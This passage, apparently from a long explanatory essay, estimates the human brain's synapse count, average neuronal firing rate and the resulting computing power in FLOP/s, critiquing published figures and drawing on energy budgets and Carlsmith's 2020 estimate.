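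All of these samples are tiny. The 63 entorhinal stacks add up to about one 35,000th of a cubic millimetre. Plaza-Alonso and colleagues argue that many small samples from several people are more informative than one large block, because human brains vary and large blocks produce unmanageable amounts of data.

Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues (2024) used the large block in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*. Surgeons had removed the tissue from a 45-year-old woman's middle temporal gyrus, a fold on the side of the brain, to reach the source of her epilepsy. The team cut it into 5,019 sections, each about 34 nanometres thick, and imaged a volume of 1.05 cubic millimetres. That is about a millionth of a brain, according to Scientific American's *A Cubic Millimeter of a Human Brain Has Been Mapped*, and the data filled 1.4 million gigabytes.

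The images contained too many synapses to count by hand, so Shapson-Coe and colleagues trained software to do it. The software found 149.9 million. People then checked a selection of axons by hand and found that it had missed 11 percent of excitatory synapses, which make the receiving neuron more likely to fire, and 35 percent of inhibitory ones, which make it less likely. About 3 percent of its detections were false. After adjusting for these errors and for misclassified synapses, the team estimated a total of 152.8 million, or 0.146 per cubic micrometre. Those error rates seem to justify a bigger adjustment. Removing the false detections and dividing by the share of synapses that the software caught gives about 180 million, or 0.17 per cubic micrometre.

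### Scaling up to the neocortex

The neocortex has a volume of about 500 cubic centimetres (the Danish men's lobes added up to 514), or 5 × 10^14 cubic micrometres. At a density of 0.41 synapses per cubic micrometre, it has 2.05 × 10^14 synapses, or 205 trillion.

Two other sources give higher densities. In *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex*, Pronold, van Meegen and colleagues (2024) built a computer model of one hemisphere, using a density of 0.66 from earlier work and assuming that it was the same throughout the cortex. A 2008 study of human cortex by DeFelipe and others, recorded in BioNumbers' *Synaptic density considering all cortical layers*, found 1.29 in men and 0.86 in women.

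| Source of the density | Synapses per cubic micrometre | Total for 500 cubic centimetres, trillions |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, 2024 | 0.146 | 73 |
| Stereology of the whole neocortex, 2001 | 0.33 (from the total) | 164 |
| Entorhinal cortex, 2025 | 0.41 | 205 |
| One layer of area 21 | 0.49 | 245 |
| Value assumed in the 2024 cortex model | 0.66 | 330 |
| Women, 2008 | 0.86 | 430 |
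| Men, 2008 | 1.29 | 645 |

The largest of the first five totals is 4.5 times the smallest, a difference of 0.65 orders of magnitude. Including the 2008 figures widens the range to almost one order of magnitude.

The Madrid group's recent densities need a small correction to represent the whole neocortex, because they cover only the neuropil, the mesh of fine fibres between the cell bodies and blood vessels. Neuropil made up 86 to 96 percent of the entorhinal cortex, depending on the layer. If it makes up 90 percent of the neocortex, and the rest has almost no synapses, the entorhinal density gives 185 trillion synapses instead of 205 trillion. That is within the interval for the 2001 count, so the two methods agree fairly well.

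The cubic-millimetre sample can also be scaled up by the second method. It contained 16,087 neurons, or one for about every 9,500 synapses. Multiplying 9,500 by the 10.2 billion cortical neurons of the Brazilian count gives 97 trillion synapses, while using the 23 billion counted in the Danish men gives 219 trillion. The same block of tissue therefore gives totals from 73 to 219 trillion, mostly because the counts of cortical neurons differ.

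### Why the densities disagree

Differences between brain regions don't easily explain the widest gap between recent measurements. Both samples came from the middle temporal gyrus, but the Madrid team's synapse density, from area 21, is more than three times that of the cubic-millimetre sample.

Part of the gap comes from what each team included in the volume. Shapson-Coe and colleagues divided by the volume of the whole block, including cell bodies, blood vessels and some white matter. Thin axons, dendrites and the fine branches of glia filled about 82 percent of the classified volume. Dividing by only that share of the block raises the density from 0.146 to 0.18, or to 0.21 with the larger correction for missed synapses. Layer also matters, because the 0.49 comes only from layer 3, one of the two layers where Shapson-Coe and colleagues found excitatory synapses most densely packed. But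 the remaining gap is more than a factor of two, which is a lot for one layer to explain.

Synapse density can differ greatly between cortical layers. In two-week-old rats, Anton-Sanchez, Bielza and colleagues (2014) found averages from 0.47 synapses per cubic micrometre in layer 6 to 1.22 in layer 4 (*Three-dimensional distribution of cortical synapses*). Applying the layer 4 density to the whole cortex would give much too high a total. But the differences are much smaller in the human entorhinal cortex, which suggests that the rat pattern doesn't hold everywhere.

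The rat tissue also shrank to 73 percent of its original volume during preparation, which would make the density look 37 percent too high if left uncorrected. Correcting for shrinkage changed the entorhinal average only from 0.42 to 0.41. Shapson-Coe and colleagues corrected for the compression caused by slicing, but their neuron density was still about a third lower than earlier estimates for human temporal cortex. If their tissue was more spread out than other samples, its synapse density would be low too.

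The two teams disagree about the kinds of synapse as well as the number. Plaza-Alonso and colleagues classified about 6 percent of entorhinal synapses as the type that is mostly inhibitory, while Shapson-Coe and colleagues estimated that 33 percent of those in their temporal sample were inhibitory. Per cubic micrometre, Shapson-Coe's team found about twice as many inhibitory synapses as Plaza-Alonso's team but about a quarter as many excitatory ones. Plaza-Alonso's team left out synapses on cell bodies. Many of these are inhibitory, but they made up only 0.4 percent of all synapses in the temporal sample. Some of the difference may be real, since the samples came from different regions. Some may also arise because the software and Plaza-Alonso's team identify and classify synapses differently.

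Older methods tended to miss synapses. An earlier study estimated density from single thin sections of the entorhinal cortex and found 0.32 and 0.27 in two layers, about 30 percent less than Plaza-Alonso and colleagues found. They suggest that the two-dimensional method is partly responsible, but the people in the earlier study were also older, and more time had passed before their brains were preserved.

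That bias cannot explain the high figures from 2008. Region is unlikely to explain them either, because they came from the temporal lobe, as did several of the group's later, lower densities. The difference the 2008 figures show between men and women is also doubtful. *The Sexual Dimorphic Synapse*, a 2022 review, contrasts these figures with a study of one layer of the temporal cortex that found two to three times as many synapses in women. Individuals in that study varied so much that the reviewers question whether the difference is meaningful.

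This comparison appears to come from *Ultrastructural heterogeneity of layer 4 excitatory synaptic boutons* (2019), which reports an average of 2.37 million synapses per cubic millimetre (0.0024 per cubic micrometre), about 1/200 of the Madrid figure for area 21. At the density of neurons in the cubic-millimetre sample, that would mean about 150 synapses per neuron. Shapson-Coe and colleagues found 2,743 neurons with at least 3,000 synapses each on their dendrites, so the 2019 figure can't describe ordinary human cortex. There may be a mistake in the units or scaling.

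"Connections" can also mean either synapses or pairs of connected neurons. There are fewer pairs than synapses, because one axon sometimes forms several synapses with the same neuron. In the automated map, 96.5 percent of connected pairs shared a single synapse. That share is probably too high, because the software often broke axons into separate pieces. When the team corrected one axon by hand, only 72 percent of its 397 partners received a single synapse from it, and one received 53. They had chosen that axon because it had an unusually strong connection, so the typical figure is probably between 72 and 96.5 percent. The relevant count for estimates of computing power is synapses, because each spike passes through all of an axon's synapses.

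### The cerebellum and the rest of the brain

The totals so far leave out the cerebellum. Most of the brain's neurons are there, but nearly all of them are granule cells, which have few synapses. According to textbooks, each has about four short dendrites with one main input per dendrite, while a neuron in the cortex has thousands of inputs. The cerebellum's large Purkinje cells are commonly estimated to receive around 200,000 inputs each, but there are only about 28 million of them. Together they would have about 6 trillion synapses, a few percent of the neocortex's total.

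Measurements in mice also suggest that the cerebellum adds relatively few synapses. Santuy, Tomás-Roca and colleagues (2020), in *Estimation of the number of synapses in the hippocampus and brain-wide*, made two proteins found in excitatory synapses glow under a light microscope. They counted the glowing dots in part of the hippocampus, counted the synapses there by volume electron microscopy, and used the ratio of dots to synapses to estimate synapse densities in more than a hundred other regions. Densities were among the highest in the neocortex and hippocampus and among the lowest in the cerebellum and brainstem. The method gives only a minimum for each region, and the ratio may be wrong outside the hippocampus, so the ranking is more useful than the exact values.

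In the four men's brains from 2009, everything outside the cortex and its white matter made up 18 percent of the mass, or about 270 grams. If the human brain follows the same pattern, this tissue adds at most roughly half of the neocortical total, which is what it would add if it were all as dense in synapses as the neocortex. The hippocampus can be denser, but it is too small to change this limit much. A neocortical total of 164 trillion would therefore mean between 164 and 250 trillion synapses for the whole brain. Leaving out the rest of the brain affects the estimate less than the choice of synapse density does.

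### From childhood to adulthood

All the human counts above come from adults, but young children's brains have more synapses per cubic micrometre. Peter Huttenlocher's 1979 study of the human frontal cortex found that synapse density peaked between ages one and two at about 50 percent above the adult average, then declined until about age 16. In 2011 Zdravko Petanjek and colleagues counted dendritic spines, the small bumps on which most excitatory synapses sit, in the prefrontal cortex. They found that spine density was two to three times the adult level in childhood and continued to decline into the twenties.

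A young child's higher synapse density doesn't always mean a higher total, because the brain is still growing. Mahon (2024), in *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, reports that the brain is half its adult size at the end of the first year and reaches full size at five or six. If the cortex grows in proportion, a one-year-old with 1.5 times the adult density has about three quarters of the adult number of synapses. By the age of six, when the brain is full size, a child's total could be 1.5 times an adult's, or perhaps more than twice if the rest of the cortex behaves like the prefrontal area. That is a difference of 0.2 to 0.4 orders of magnitude. An adult count is the right one for matching what an adult brain does, but it may understate the number of synapses the brain had while it was learning most quickly.

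### Whether to divide by two

Nowinski wanted to know how much computer storage a list of every synapse in the brain would need. To estimate the number of synapses, he multiplied the number of neurons by the number of synapses per neuron. He then halved the result because, he reasoned, each synapse joins two neurons and would otherwise be counted twice.

Halving the product of neurons and synapses per neuron is correct if "synapses per neuron" includes both the synapses through which a neuron receives signals and those through which it sends them. Suppose three neurons form a ring and each sends one synapse to the next, making three synapses in total. Each neuron has one incoming and one outgoing synapse, so three neurons times two gives six, and halving that gives the correct total. But if the figure includes only incoming synapses, three times one is already correct, and halving it would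 give one and a half.

Most published ratios are of the second kind. *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* (Eichler, Kruse and colleagues, 2025) cites a modelled estimate that one large neuron in the upper cortex receives 20,000 to 30,000 excitatory synapses. These are all inputs, so the figure needs no halving. Multiplying it by the number of neurons in the brain would give too high a total, however, because most neurons are much smaller. A ratio calculated by dividing synapses by neurons needs no halving either, because multiplying it by the number of neurons gives the original total.

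Nowinski's lowest value, 1,000 synapses per neuron, is a ratio of this kind. He takes it partly from a textbook by Eric Kandel and others that gives 10^14 synapses for the whole brain, or 1,000 for each of 100 billion neurons. His formula turns these numbers into 5 × 10^13, half the textbook's total. His highest value, 30,000, comes from a study by DeFelipe that found 4,483,400 synapses and 158 neurons in samples of cortex. In the outermost layer, it found only five neurons and about 100,000 synapses for each. Most of those synapses must have belonged to neurons whose bodies lay deeper, so the ratio describes the tissue, not each neuron's own contacts. Halving this ratio also gives too low a total.

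For these two values, the convention lowers the estimate by 0.3 orders of magnitude. The top of Nowinski's range is still far too high because he multiplies 30,000 synapses per neuron, a ratio for the cortex, by as many as 138 billion neurons, most of which would be cerebellar granule cells. Even after halving, that gives about 2 × 10^15 synapses. His range starts at 1.5 × 10^13, so it covers more than two orders of magnitude. That may be harmless for planning storage, but it is much wider than the measurements justify.

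### Where the range of 10^14 to 10^15 comes from

Writers often say that the brain has 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion (10^14 to 10^15) synapses. In *Scale of the Human Brain*, AI Impacts looked for the origin of this range and found the numbers on a website about memory that gave no citation or explanation. The range most likely comes from multiplying two common textbook figures, 100 billion neurons and 1,000 to 10,000 synapses for a typical neuron, which gives exactly 10^14 to 10^15. But no single "typical neuron" can represent both a cortical cell with thousands of inputs and a granule cell with only a few.

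Other well-known totals have similar problems. AI Impacts quotes a Wikipedia figure of 7 × 10^14, from 100 billion neurons with 7,000 synapses each, and suspects an error. The 7,000 matches the figure for the neocortex, which has about a fifth of the brain's neurons, so applying it to the whole brain makes the total several times too large. BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cortex* lists 3.6 × 10^14 for the cortex alone, from a 2005 review that gives 29,800 synapses per neuron. The database's editors could not find that ratio in the study the review cites. Drachman's article also gives the cortex about a trillion synapses per cubic centimetre. At that density, a cortex of 500 cubic centimetres would have 500 trillion synapses, more than three times the article's own total.

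Measurements support the lower part of the common range much better than the upper part. The recent densities and the 2001 count give 73 to 330 trillion synapses for the neocortex. Adding up to 50% for the rest of the brain gives a range of roughly 10^14 to 5 × 10^14, a factor of five, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. The true number could lie somewhat outside that range because the samples are few. Technical difficulties and a shortage of suitable tissue have slowed this work in humans (Rollenhagen and Lübke, 2025, *The synaptic organization of the human temporal lobe neocortex*). To reach 10^15, however, the neocortex and the rest of the brain would need an average of about 1.3 synapses per cubic micrometre. Only the 2008 figure for men comes close, and the same group's later measurements in the temporal lobe are much lower.

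Some older estimates of the brain's computing power used synapse counts that now look wrong. Freitas's 10^13 is about a sixteenth of the 2001 count for the neocortex alone. The 10^15 that Merkle and Tegmark used is at least twice, and perhaps ten times, what current measurements suggest. Bostrom's 5 × 10^14 is at the top of the range those measurements support, and Kurzweil's 10^14 is at the bottom.

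## How often neurons fire

A synapse is active only when a spike reaches it, so forecasters need an average firing rate as well as a synapse count. The early estimates assumed rates from 1 to 200 Hz. Researchers can check these figures by recording the spikes of individual neurons with electrodes, or by calculating how many spikes the brain has the energy to produce.

### What electrodes miss

An electrode close to a neuron picks up a small change in voltage each time the neuron spikes. *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* (Levenstein and Okun, 2022) explains that until about 2010, most researchers pushed a single metal electrode slowly through the cortex, searching for a cell that was firing, so they mostly found busy cells. Studies cited in AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* recorded averages of about 4 Hz in the visual cortex of anaesthetized cats and 14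 to 18 Hz in a visual area of awake macaques, but only from cells that responded to images. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* (Burroni, Taylor and colleagues, 2017) gives a range of 0.15 to 16 Hz for rodents, with means of 1.5 to 4 Hz.

Shoham and colleagues, whom AI Impacts quotes, argued that electrodes miss most neurons. An electrode should detect spikes from any neuron within a certain distance of its tip. If many neurons are within that distance and the electrode picks up only a few, the others must fire rarely or never. They concluded that at least 90 percent of neurons are silent.

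The argument depends on how many neurons are within range. Levenstein and Okun put hundreds within about 50 micrometres of the tip. That seems too many for human cortex. At a common estimate of 40,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, a sphere with a radius of 50 micrometres contains only about 20. The number rises with the cube of the radius, so a slightly longer range would restore much of the argument, but the 90 percent figure is clearly not a direct count.

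Glass pipettes allow a fairer test because a researcher can place one against a cell without waiting for it to fire. Levenstein and Okun describe one such study of the barrel cortex, the area that handles touch from a rodent's whiskers. Only 14 of the 106 neurons (13 percent) fired less than once in 100 seconds. That low share is good reason to doubt Saak Ovsepian's argument that the great majority of neurons never fire at all. The blogger Neuroskeptic, in *Silent Neurons*, was not convinced by it either.

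The pipette recordings confirmed that most neurons fire slowly. In the auditory cortex of awake rats, most had low rates and a few had high ones, and the logarithms of the rates formed roughly a bell curve. This puts the average well above the rate of a typical cell. If nine out of ten neurons fire at 0.1 Hz and the other fires at 5 Hz, the average is 0.59 Hz, almost six times the typical rate. Estimates of computing power should use the average, because the busy cells' spikes also have to pass through synapses. The average will be too high if a sample contains too many busy cells, and too low if it misses the few very busy ones.

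### Newer probes

Neuropixels probes, thin silicon needles with hundreds of electrodes, can record many neurons at once, and researchers don't have to search for an active one. Surgeons have begun to use them in people. *Laminar organization of cellular microcircuits modulating human interictal epileptiform discharges* (Silva, Marathe and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings of 1,152 neurons at nine sites in four patients, with up to 189 at a single site.

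These recordings still can't provide a normal human average. The tissue was epileptic, and the surgeons were about to remove it. Silva and colleagues also chose the nine sites from 24 recordings because those sites showed the abnormal bursts of activity the team wanted to study. Each recording had 520 to 1,380 seconds of clean data, in which a neuron firing at 0.01 Hz would produce only 5 to 14 spikes. Software that identifies neurons from the shape of their spikes can easily miss a cell with so few.

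Researchers also discard data from cells and patients with little spiking, usually for good reasons. *Differential encoding of temporally evolving color patterns across nearby V1 neurons* automatically excluded any unit that fired below 0.5 Hz. *Optimal inter-electrode distances for maximizing single unit yield per electrode* reuses Neuropixels data from three human patients but leaves one out because the recording contained so little spiking. Neither study set out to measure average firing rates, but an average taken from such data will be too high.

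### Dividing the energy by the cost of a spike

Spikes use energy because sodium flows into the neuron and potassium flows out, and a protein called the sodium-potassium pump then has to move them back. The pump runs on ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel, and one ATP moves three sodium atoms. If researchers know how much ATP the cortex can spend on spikes and how much each spike costs, they can calculate the average rate:

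**ATP available for spikes per second ÷ (number of neurons × ATP per spike) = average firing rate**

*An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (Attwell and Laughlin, 2001) estimated how much energy rodent neurons would use for signalling if they fired at an average of 4 Hz. Spikes travelling along the cell took 47 percent of this energy, and their effects on receiving neurons took 34 percent. The total was about 30 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute, slightly below the 33 to 50 that other researchers had measured in rat cortex for all uses, so a rat's brain could supply enough energy for an average of 4 Hz.

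Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, worked backward for people, from the energy supply to the firing rate. The human neocortex, at 475 grams, uses enough glucose to make about 3.4 × 10^21 ATP molecules a minute. Experiments that switch off the pump suggest that it uses about half of this, or 1.7 × 10^21. Keeping neurons and glia at their resting voltage takes 1.3 × 10^21, which leaves 3.9 × 10^20 a minute for spikes, or about 3.4 × 10^8 ATP per second for each of the 19 billion neurons.

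Lennie then scaled up the rodent estimate of the energy used per spike, because human cortical neurons have longer fibres and more synapses. The result was 2.4 × 10^9 ATP per spike, of which the pump uses 2.2 × 10^9. Dividing 3.4 × 10^8 by 2.2 × 10^9 gives 0.16 Hz, or one spike every six seconds. If a strong signal is ten spikes in a fifth of a second, the cortex has enough energy for one neuron in 312 to send one at any moment, provided all the others are silent.

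This also explains why rat neurons can average 4 Hz and human neurons can't. By Lennie's estimate, a human spike uses 3.3 times as much energy as a rat's, while a gram of human cortex uses a third as much glucose. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) found that glucose use per neuron varies by only 40 percent across six species of rodents and primates, including humans. If larger neurons get no more glucose, they must fire less often. Rates from animal recordings therefore can't simply be substituted for human ones.

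The supplement to Lennie's paper suggests that a single source of uncertainty can have a large effect on the result, although Lennie writes that none does. If the pump uses 40 percent of the cortex's energy instead of 50, the rate falls to 0.02 Hz, and if it uses 60 percent, the rate rises to 0.30 Hz. Published estimates of the pump's share cover that whole range. The result is so sensitive because the energy for spikes is what remains after subtracting one large number from another. The highest published figure for glucose use would raise the rate to 0.51 Hz. Lennie also combined several assumptions that all tend to understate the energy needed, including less reliable synapses and a richer energy supply, and got 0.94 Hz.

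The number of cortical neurons, on which estimates differ twofold, has much less effect on the firing rate. Halving neuron density raises the rate only to 0.23 Hz, because the same axons, dendrites and synapses would be divided among fewer neurons.

### Cheaper spikes

The rodent budget, and later Lennie's, relied on a measurement from the giant axon of a squid. During a spike in that axon, sodium is still flowing in while potassium flows out, and the two currents partly cancel. The cell therefore has to admit about four times as much sodium as it would if the flows did not overlap, and the pump must then remove all of it.

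Mammalian neurons are more efficient. Alle, Roth and Geiger (2009), in *Energy-efficient action potentials in hippocampal mossy fibers*, found that in one type of rat axon the sodium current fades quickly and the potassium current starts late. The two hardly overlap, so a spike uses only 1.3 times the theoretical minimum energy. For neurons of the cerebral cortex, Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, used a measured factor of 1.24. This lowered the estimated energy of the spike itself by 69 percent, but total signalling energy by only 32 percent, because the energy needed for synapses and resting voltages stayed the same.

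Published figures for the energy used per spike don't all include the same things, so the size of this revision is easy to misread. *The Relationship between Sparseness and Energy Consumption of Neural Networks* uses the older figure of 3.84 × 10^8 ATP, and Burroni and colleagues use the newer 1.19 × 10^8. Both are for the spike alone, in a rodent-sized neuron. Lennie's 2.4 × 10^9 is for a human neuron and includes everything that happens at its synapses. Someone who compared it with 1.19 × 10^8 would mistakenly conclude that the energy per spike had been revised down 20-fold, and would raise the firing rate from 0.16 Hz to more than 3 Hz.

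| What the cost covers | Overlap factor of 4 | Overlap factor of 1.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Spike alone, rodent neuron | 3.84 × 10^8 ATP | 1.19 × 10^8 ATP |
| Spike alone, human neuron | 9.2 × 10^8 ATP | 2.9 × 10^8 ATP |
| Spike and synapses, human neuron | 2.4 × 10^9 ATP | about 1.8 × 10^9 ATP |

The relevant figures are in the bottom row, where the total energy per spike falls by about a quarter and the part used by the pump falls from 2.2 × 10^9 to about 1.6 × 10^9 ATP. With Lennie's other figures unchanged, the average firing rate rises from 0.16 to 0.22 Hz. The same correction raises the lenient estimate more, from 0.94 Hz to roughly 1.5 Hz, because Lennie's lenient assumptions already assigned little energy to the synapses, so the spike itself accounted for most of the total.

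The share of energy that goes to spikes is a bigger source of disagreement. Lennie puts it at 13 percent. *The restless brain* reports that a variety of approaches put 60 to 80 percent of the brain's energy into signalling that spikes set off, though it advises caution about the basis for the estimate. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* cites a study of rats and humans in which signalling used about four times as much energy as everything else, or about 80 percent of the total. If the cortex uses 60 to 80 percent of Lennie's figure for its energy supply on spikes, its neurons can fire at an average of 1.0 to 1.4 Hz, given the revised estimate of energy per spike. The energy evidence therefore supports an average between about 0.2 and 1.5 Hz in the human cortex. Better measurements of the share of energy that goes to spikes would narrow this range more than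 further work on the energy each spike uses.

### From 100 Hz to 0.1–2 Hz

The energy budgets are very hard to reconcile with the 100 and 200 Hz that Bostrom and Kurzweil used. Lennie calculated that an average of 100 Hz would need 79 times the cortex's normal energy. If each spike uses less energy than he assumed, the figure falls to about 60 times, which is still impossible. Even 10 Hz would take nearly seven times the normal supply. The old figures may have come from mistaking a peak rate for an average, since neurons in a monkey's cortex can briefly reach 100 Hz during a task.

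AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) uses Lennie's figure of 0.16 Hz for the cortex and describes an average much above 1 Hz as unlikely. For the whole brain, AI Impacts estimated 0.1 to 2 Hz and kept 100 Hz only as "a high upper bound". Carlsmith later used 0.1 to 1 Hz. AI Impacts calls its two supporting arguments relatively weak, and both have problems.

The first argument extends Lennie's result from the cortex to the rest of the brain. It assumes that energy use is proportional to volume multiplied by firing rate. The cortex uses 44 percent of the brain's energy but, by AI Impacts' figures, makes up 80 percent of its volume, so the rest of the brain must fire faster. This gives a whole-brain average of 0.29 Hz, or 1.82 Hz if the cortex averages 1 Hz.

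But the two percentages are based on different cortex volumes. Lennie calculated the 44 percent for a cortex of 475 cubic centimetres, about 37 percent of the brain, while the 80 percent comes from another source, which put the neocortex at 1,006 cubic centimetres. The larger volume probably includes white matter, as did the cortex in Azevedo and colleagues' figure of 82 percent of brain mass. Replacing 80 percent with 37 percent in the formula lowers the whole-brain average from 0.29 to 0.13 Hz, which is below the rate in the cortex.

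In its second argument, AI Impacts divides the firing rates recorded in cats and macaques, 3 to 18 Hz, by ten to allow for the 90 percent of neurons that are supposedly silent. The result, 0.3 to 1.8 Hz, agrees well with the energy estimate. But if only 13 percent of neurons are silent, there is no reason to divide by exactly ten. Some correction for busy cells is still necessary, and human neurons probably fire more slowly than those of cats or macaques, but nobody has measured the size of either effect. The agreement between the two arguments is therefore weaker support than it looks. The range of 0.1 to 2 Hz is still reasonable for the cortex because the energy evidence alone supports it.

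### The cerebellum

The cortex has only about a fifth of the brain's neurons, and its average firing rate may not hold for the cerebellum, which has most of the rest. Howarth and colleagues drew up a separate energy budget for the rodent cerebellum. They used a rate of 50 Hz for its large Purkinje cells. They assumed 3 Hz for the tiny granule cells because they could find no good measurement.

Energy sets only a loose limit on the granule cells' rate. Keeping cells at their resting voltage takes 54 percent of the cerebellum's signalling energy, compared with 20 percent in the cerebral cortex, so spikes use a smaller share. Doubling the granule cells' rate from 3 to 6 Hz would raise signalling energy by only 17 percent. The energy budget predicts that signalling uses 12.8 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute, compared with a measured total of 20.5 for all uses. If routine cell upkeep took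 a quarter of the measured total, the low end of the usual estimates, the remainder could support granule cells at 6 or 7 Hz.

This makes "the average firing rate of the brain" ambiguous. Suppose human granule cells fire at 3 Hz and cortical neurons at 0.22 Hz. Because granule cells are so numerous, the average over all neurons is about 2.4 Hz. But an estimate of computing power depends on the average over synapses, and granule cells supply few of those. If the 333 trillion synapses implied by Lennie's figures receive spikes at 0.22 Hz, and the roughly 6 trillion on Purkinje cells at 3 Hz, the average synapse receives 0.27 spikes per second. Multiplying the brain's synapses by 2.4 Hz would overestimate the number of spikes they receive about ninefold.

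### More synapses, fewer spikes

Synapses account for most of the energy a spike uses. In Lennie's original budget, 52 percent goes to the currents that a spike sets off in receiving neurons and another 9 percent to releasing and recycling the chemicals that carry the signal. After the correction for more energy-efficient spikes, the synaptic share rises to about 83 percent. A neuron with twice as many synapses uses almost twice as much energy per spike, so with the same energy supply it must fire roughly half as often. An equation in *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information* expresses the same link for glucose use, with one term for resting use, one that grows with the firing rate and one that grows with the density of synapses.

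Lennie assumed 0.7 synapses per cubic micrometre, which gives the 333 trillion, about twice the 2001 count of 164 trillion for the neocortex. With fewer synapses, each spike uses less energy, so the same supply allows more spikes. The table below shows the firing rate recalculated for four of the synapse totals, using Lennie's energy supply and number of neurons and the revised energy per spike.

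| Synapses in the neocortex, trillions | Affordable rate, Hz | Spikes through synapses per second, trillions |
|---|---|---|
| 73 | 0.60 | 44 |
| 164 | 0.37 | 61 |
| 333 | 0.22 | 73 |
| 645 | 0.12 | 80 |

The synapse count rises almost ninefold from the top of the table to the bottom, but the number of spikes through synapses per second less than doubles. Someone who treated synapse count and firing rate as independent could pair 73 trillion synapses with 0.12 Hz, or 645 trillion with 0.60 Hz, and would get a range of 9 to 390 trillion spikes through synapses per second, a factor of more than 40.

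The errors cancel only when the firing rate comes from an energy budget. If a forecaster takes the rate from electrode recordings, an error in the synapse count carries through in full. The calculation also assumes that every synapse takes the same energy to operate. Lennie assumed that half of the spikes arriving at a synapse fail to release any transmitter, and a cortex with more synapses might compensate with weaker or less reliable ones. An error in the energy supply doesn't cancel, because it moves every row in the same direction. If spikes take 60 to 80 percent of the cortex's energy instead of 13 percent, the 73 trillion in the third row becomes about 340 to 450 trillion.

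## From cells and spikes to operations per second

After estimating how many spikes pass through synapses each second, a forecaster must finally decide how much arithmetic a computer needs to stand in for each one. The fullest attempt at this is Carlsmith's 2020 study, which Cotra's forecast draws on. Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any mental task a human brain can, given the right software.

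An amount of computation can be enough to do what the brain does without being the least possible. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when an old one already crosses the river. Counting the old bridge's bricks shows how many are enough, but a better engineer might need far fewer. Carlsmith also doubts that the brain has a single "equivalent" in FLOP/s, just as a steel bridge has no obvious equivalent in bricks.

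### Carlsmith's main estimate

Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the cost of modelling the signals that cells send each other. The main calculation has two steps:

**10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 Hz = 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second**

**10^13 to 10^15 spikes × 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s**

The synapse range is the textbook one, and the firing rate comes mainly from Lennie's energy budget. Carlsmith thinks an average rate of 10 Hz is possible but unlikely. That rate would raise the top of the compute range to 10^18 operations per second.

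His best guess is near the middle. For one type of brain model, his median is around 10^15 FLOP/s, about what ten V100 chips could do in 2020. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough to match the brain, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at less than 10 percent. These probabilities are his own judgments, and he warns that the experts he consulted were not a representative sample and may have leaned towards low figures.

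The revision from 100 billion neurons to 86 billion does not affect any of this. Carlsmith cites the 2009 count in a note but rounds to 100 billion in the text, and he takes a range for the synapse total from the literature.

Of the four orders of magnitude between 10^13 and 10^17, two come from the biological counts and two from the number of operations per spike. Better counts would narrow only the first two. The synapse densities and energy budgets described earlier suggest about 40 to 450 trillion spikes through synapses per second in the cortex, a range of one order of magnitude instead of two. With 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike, that gives 4 × 10^13 to 4.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s. On a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of the remaining uncertainty comes from the number of operations per spike.

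### What one operation per spike leaves out

In the low estimate, a spike's arrival counts as a single addition. This assumes that the spike has a fixed effect that happens all at once.

A spike triggers the release of a synapse's chemical signal only some of the time, so the same synapse can respond differently to identical spikes. Carlsmith expects that imitating this randomness takes little computation, because a computer can draw a random number from a simple distribution. Most network models leave it out. Erik De Schutter, one of the neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted, considered it an open question whether the brain controls the randomness in more complicated ways.

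The effect of a spike also rises and fades over several milliseconds as channels in the receiving membrane open and close. Timing can matter because two inputs may trigger a spike if they overlap but not if they arrive further apart. In a 2010 estimate that Carlsmith discusses, Rahul Sarpeshkar assigned 40 FLOPs to this response, plus one to multiplying by the synaptic weight and at least 10 to learning, for a total of about 50 per spike. He multiplied this by 240 trillion synapses and a firing rate of 5 Hz to get 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

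Sarpeshkar meant this estimate as a lower bound, but the human cortex appears to lack the energy to sustain 5 Hz. With 164 trillion synapses and the 0.37 Hz that Lennie's revised energy budget allows for that number, the same 50 FLOPs per spike give 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Most of the twentyfold drop comes from the firing rate. Carlsmith chose 100 FLOPs as his upper figure partly to cover Sarpeshkar's 40 and leave some room for anything else the simple model omits. Two of his experts thought a model could summarize the rise and fall of the response with little computation or ignore it.

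### Charging for every time step

Counting operations per spike also assumes that an idle synapse needs no computation. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at each short time step, whether or not a spike has arrived. With steps of one millisecond, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second. Even at one FLOP per update, the low end of that range equals the top of Carlsmith's main range.

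A synapse would then need 1,000 updates a second whether its neuron fires at 0.1 Hz or 100 Hz, so the estimate would still scale with the number of synapses but would not depend on the long-disputed average firing rate. Carlsmith regards the updates between spikes as an engineering inefficiency that better hardware could avoid, though he acknowledges that this choice is "doing a lot of work" in his estimate. At least one large simulation already updates its synapses only when spikes arrive.

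It is harder to avoid time steps when modelling a neuron's decision to fire. There are at least 1,000 times fewer neurons than synapses, so this cost might seem negligible. But a model may need to check each neuron's voltage 1,000 times a second, while the average synapse receives a spike once a second or less, and the two differences roughly cancel. The cost depends on the neuron model:

| Model of one neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons |
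|---|---|---|
| Simple on-off rule from artificial networks, every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking model | 13,000 | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley equations, one compartment | 1.2 million | about 10^17 |
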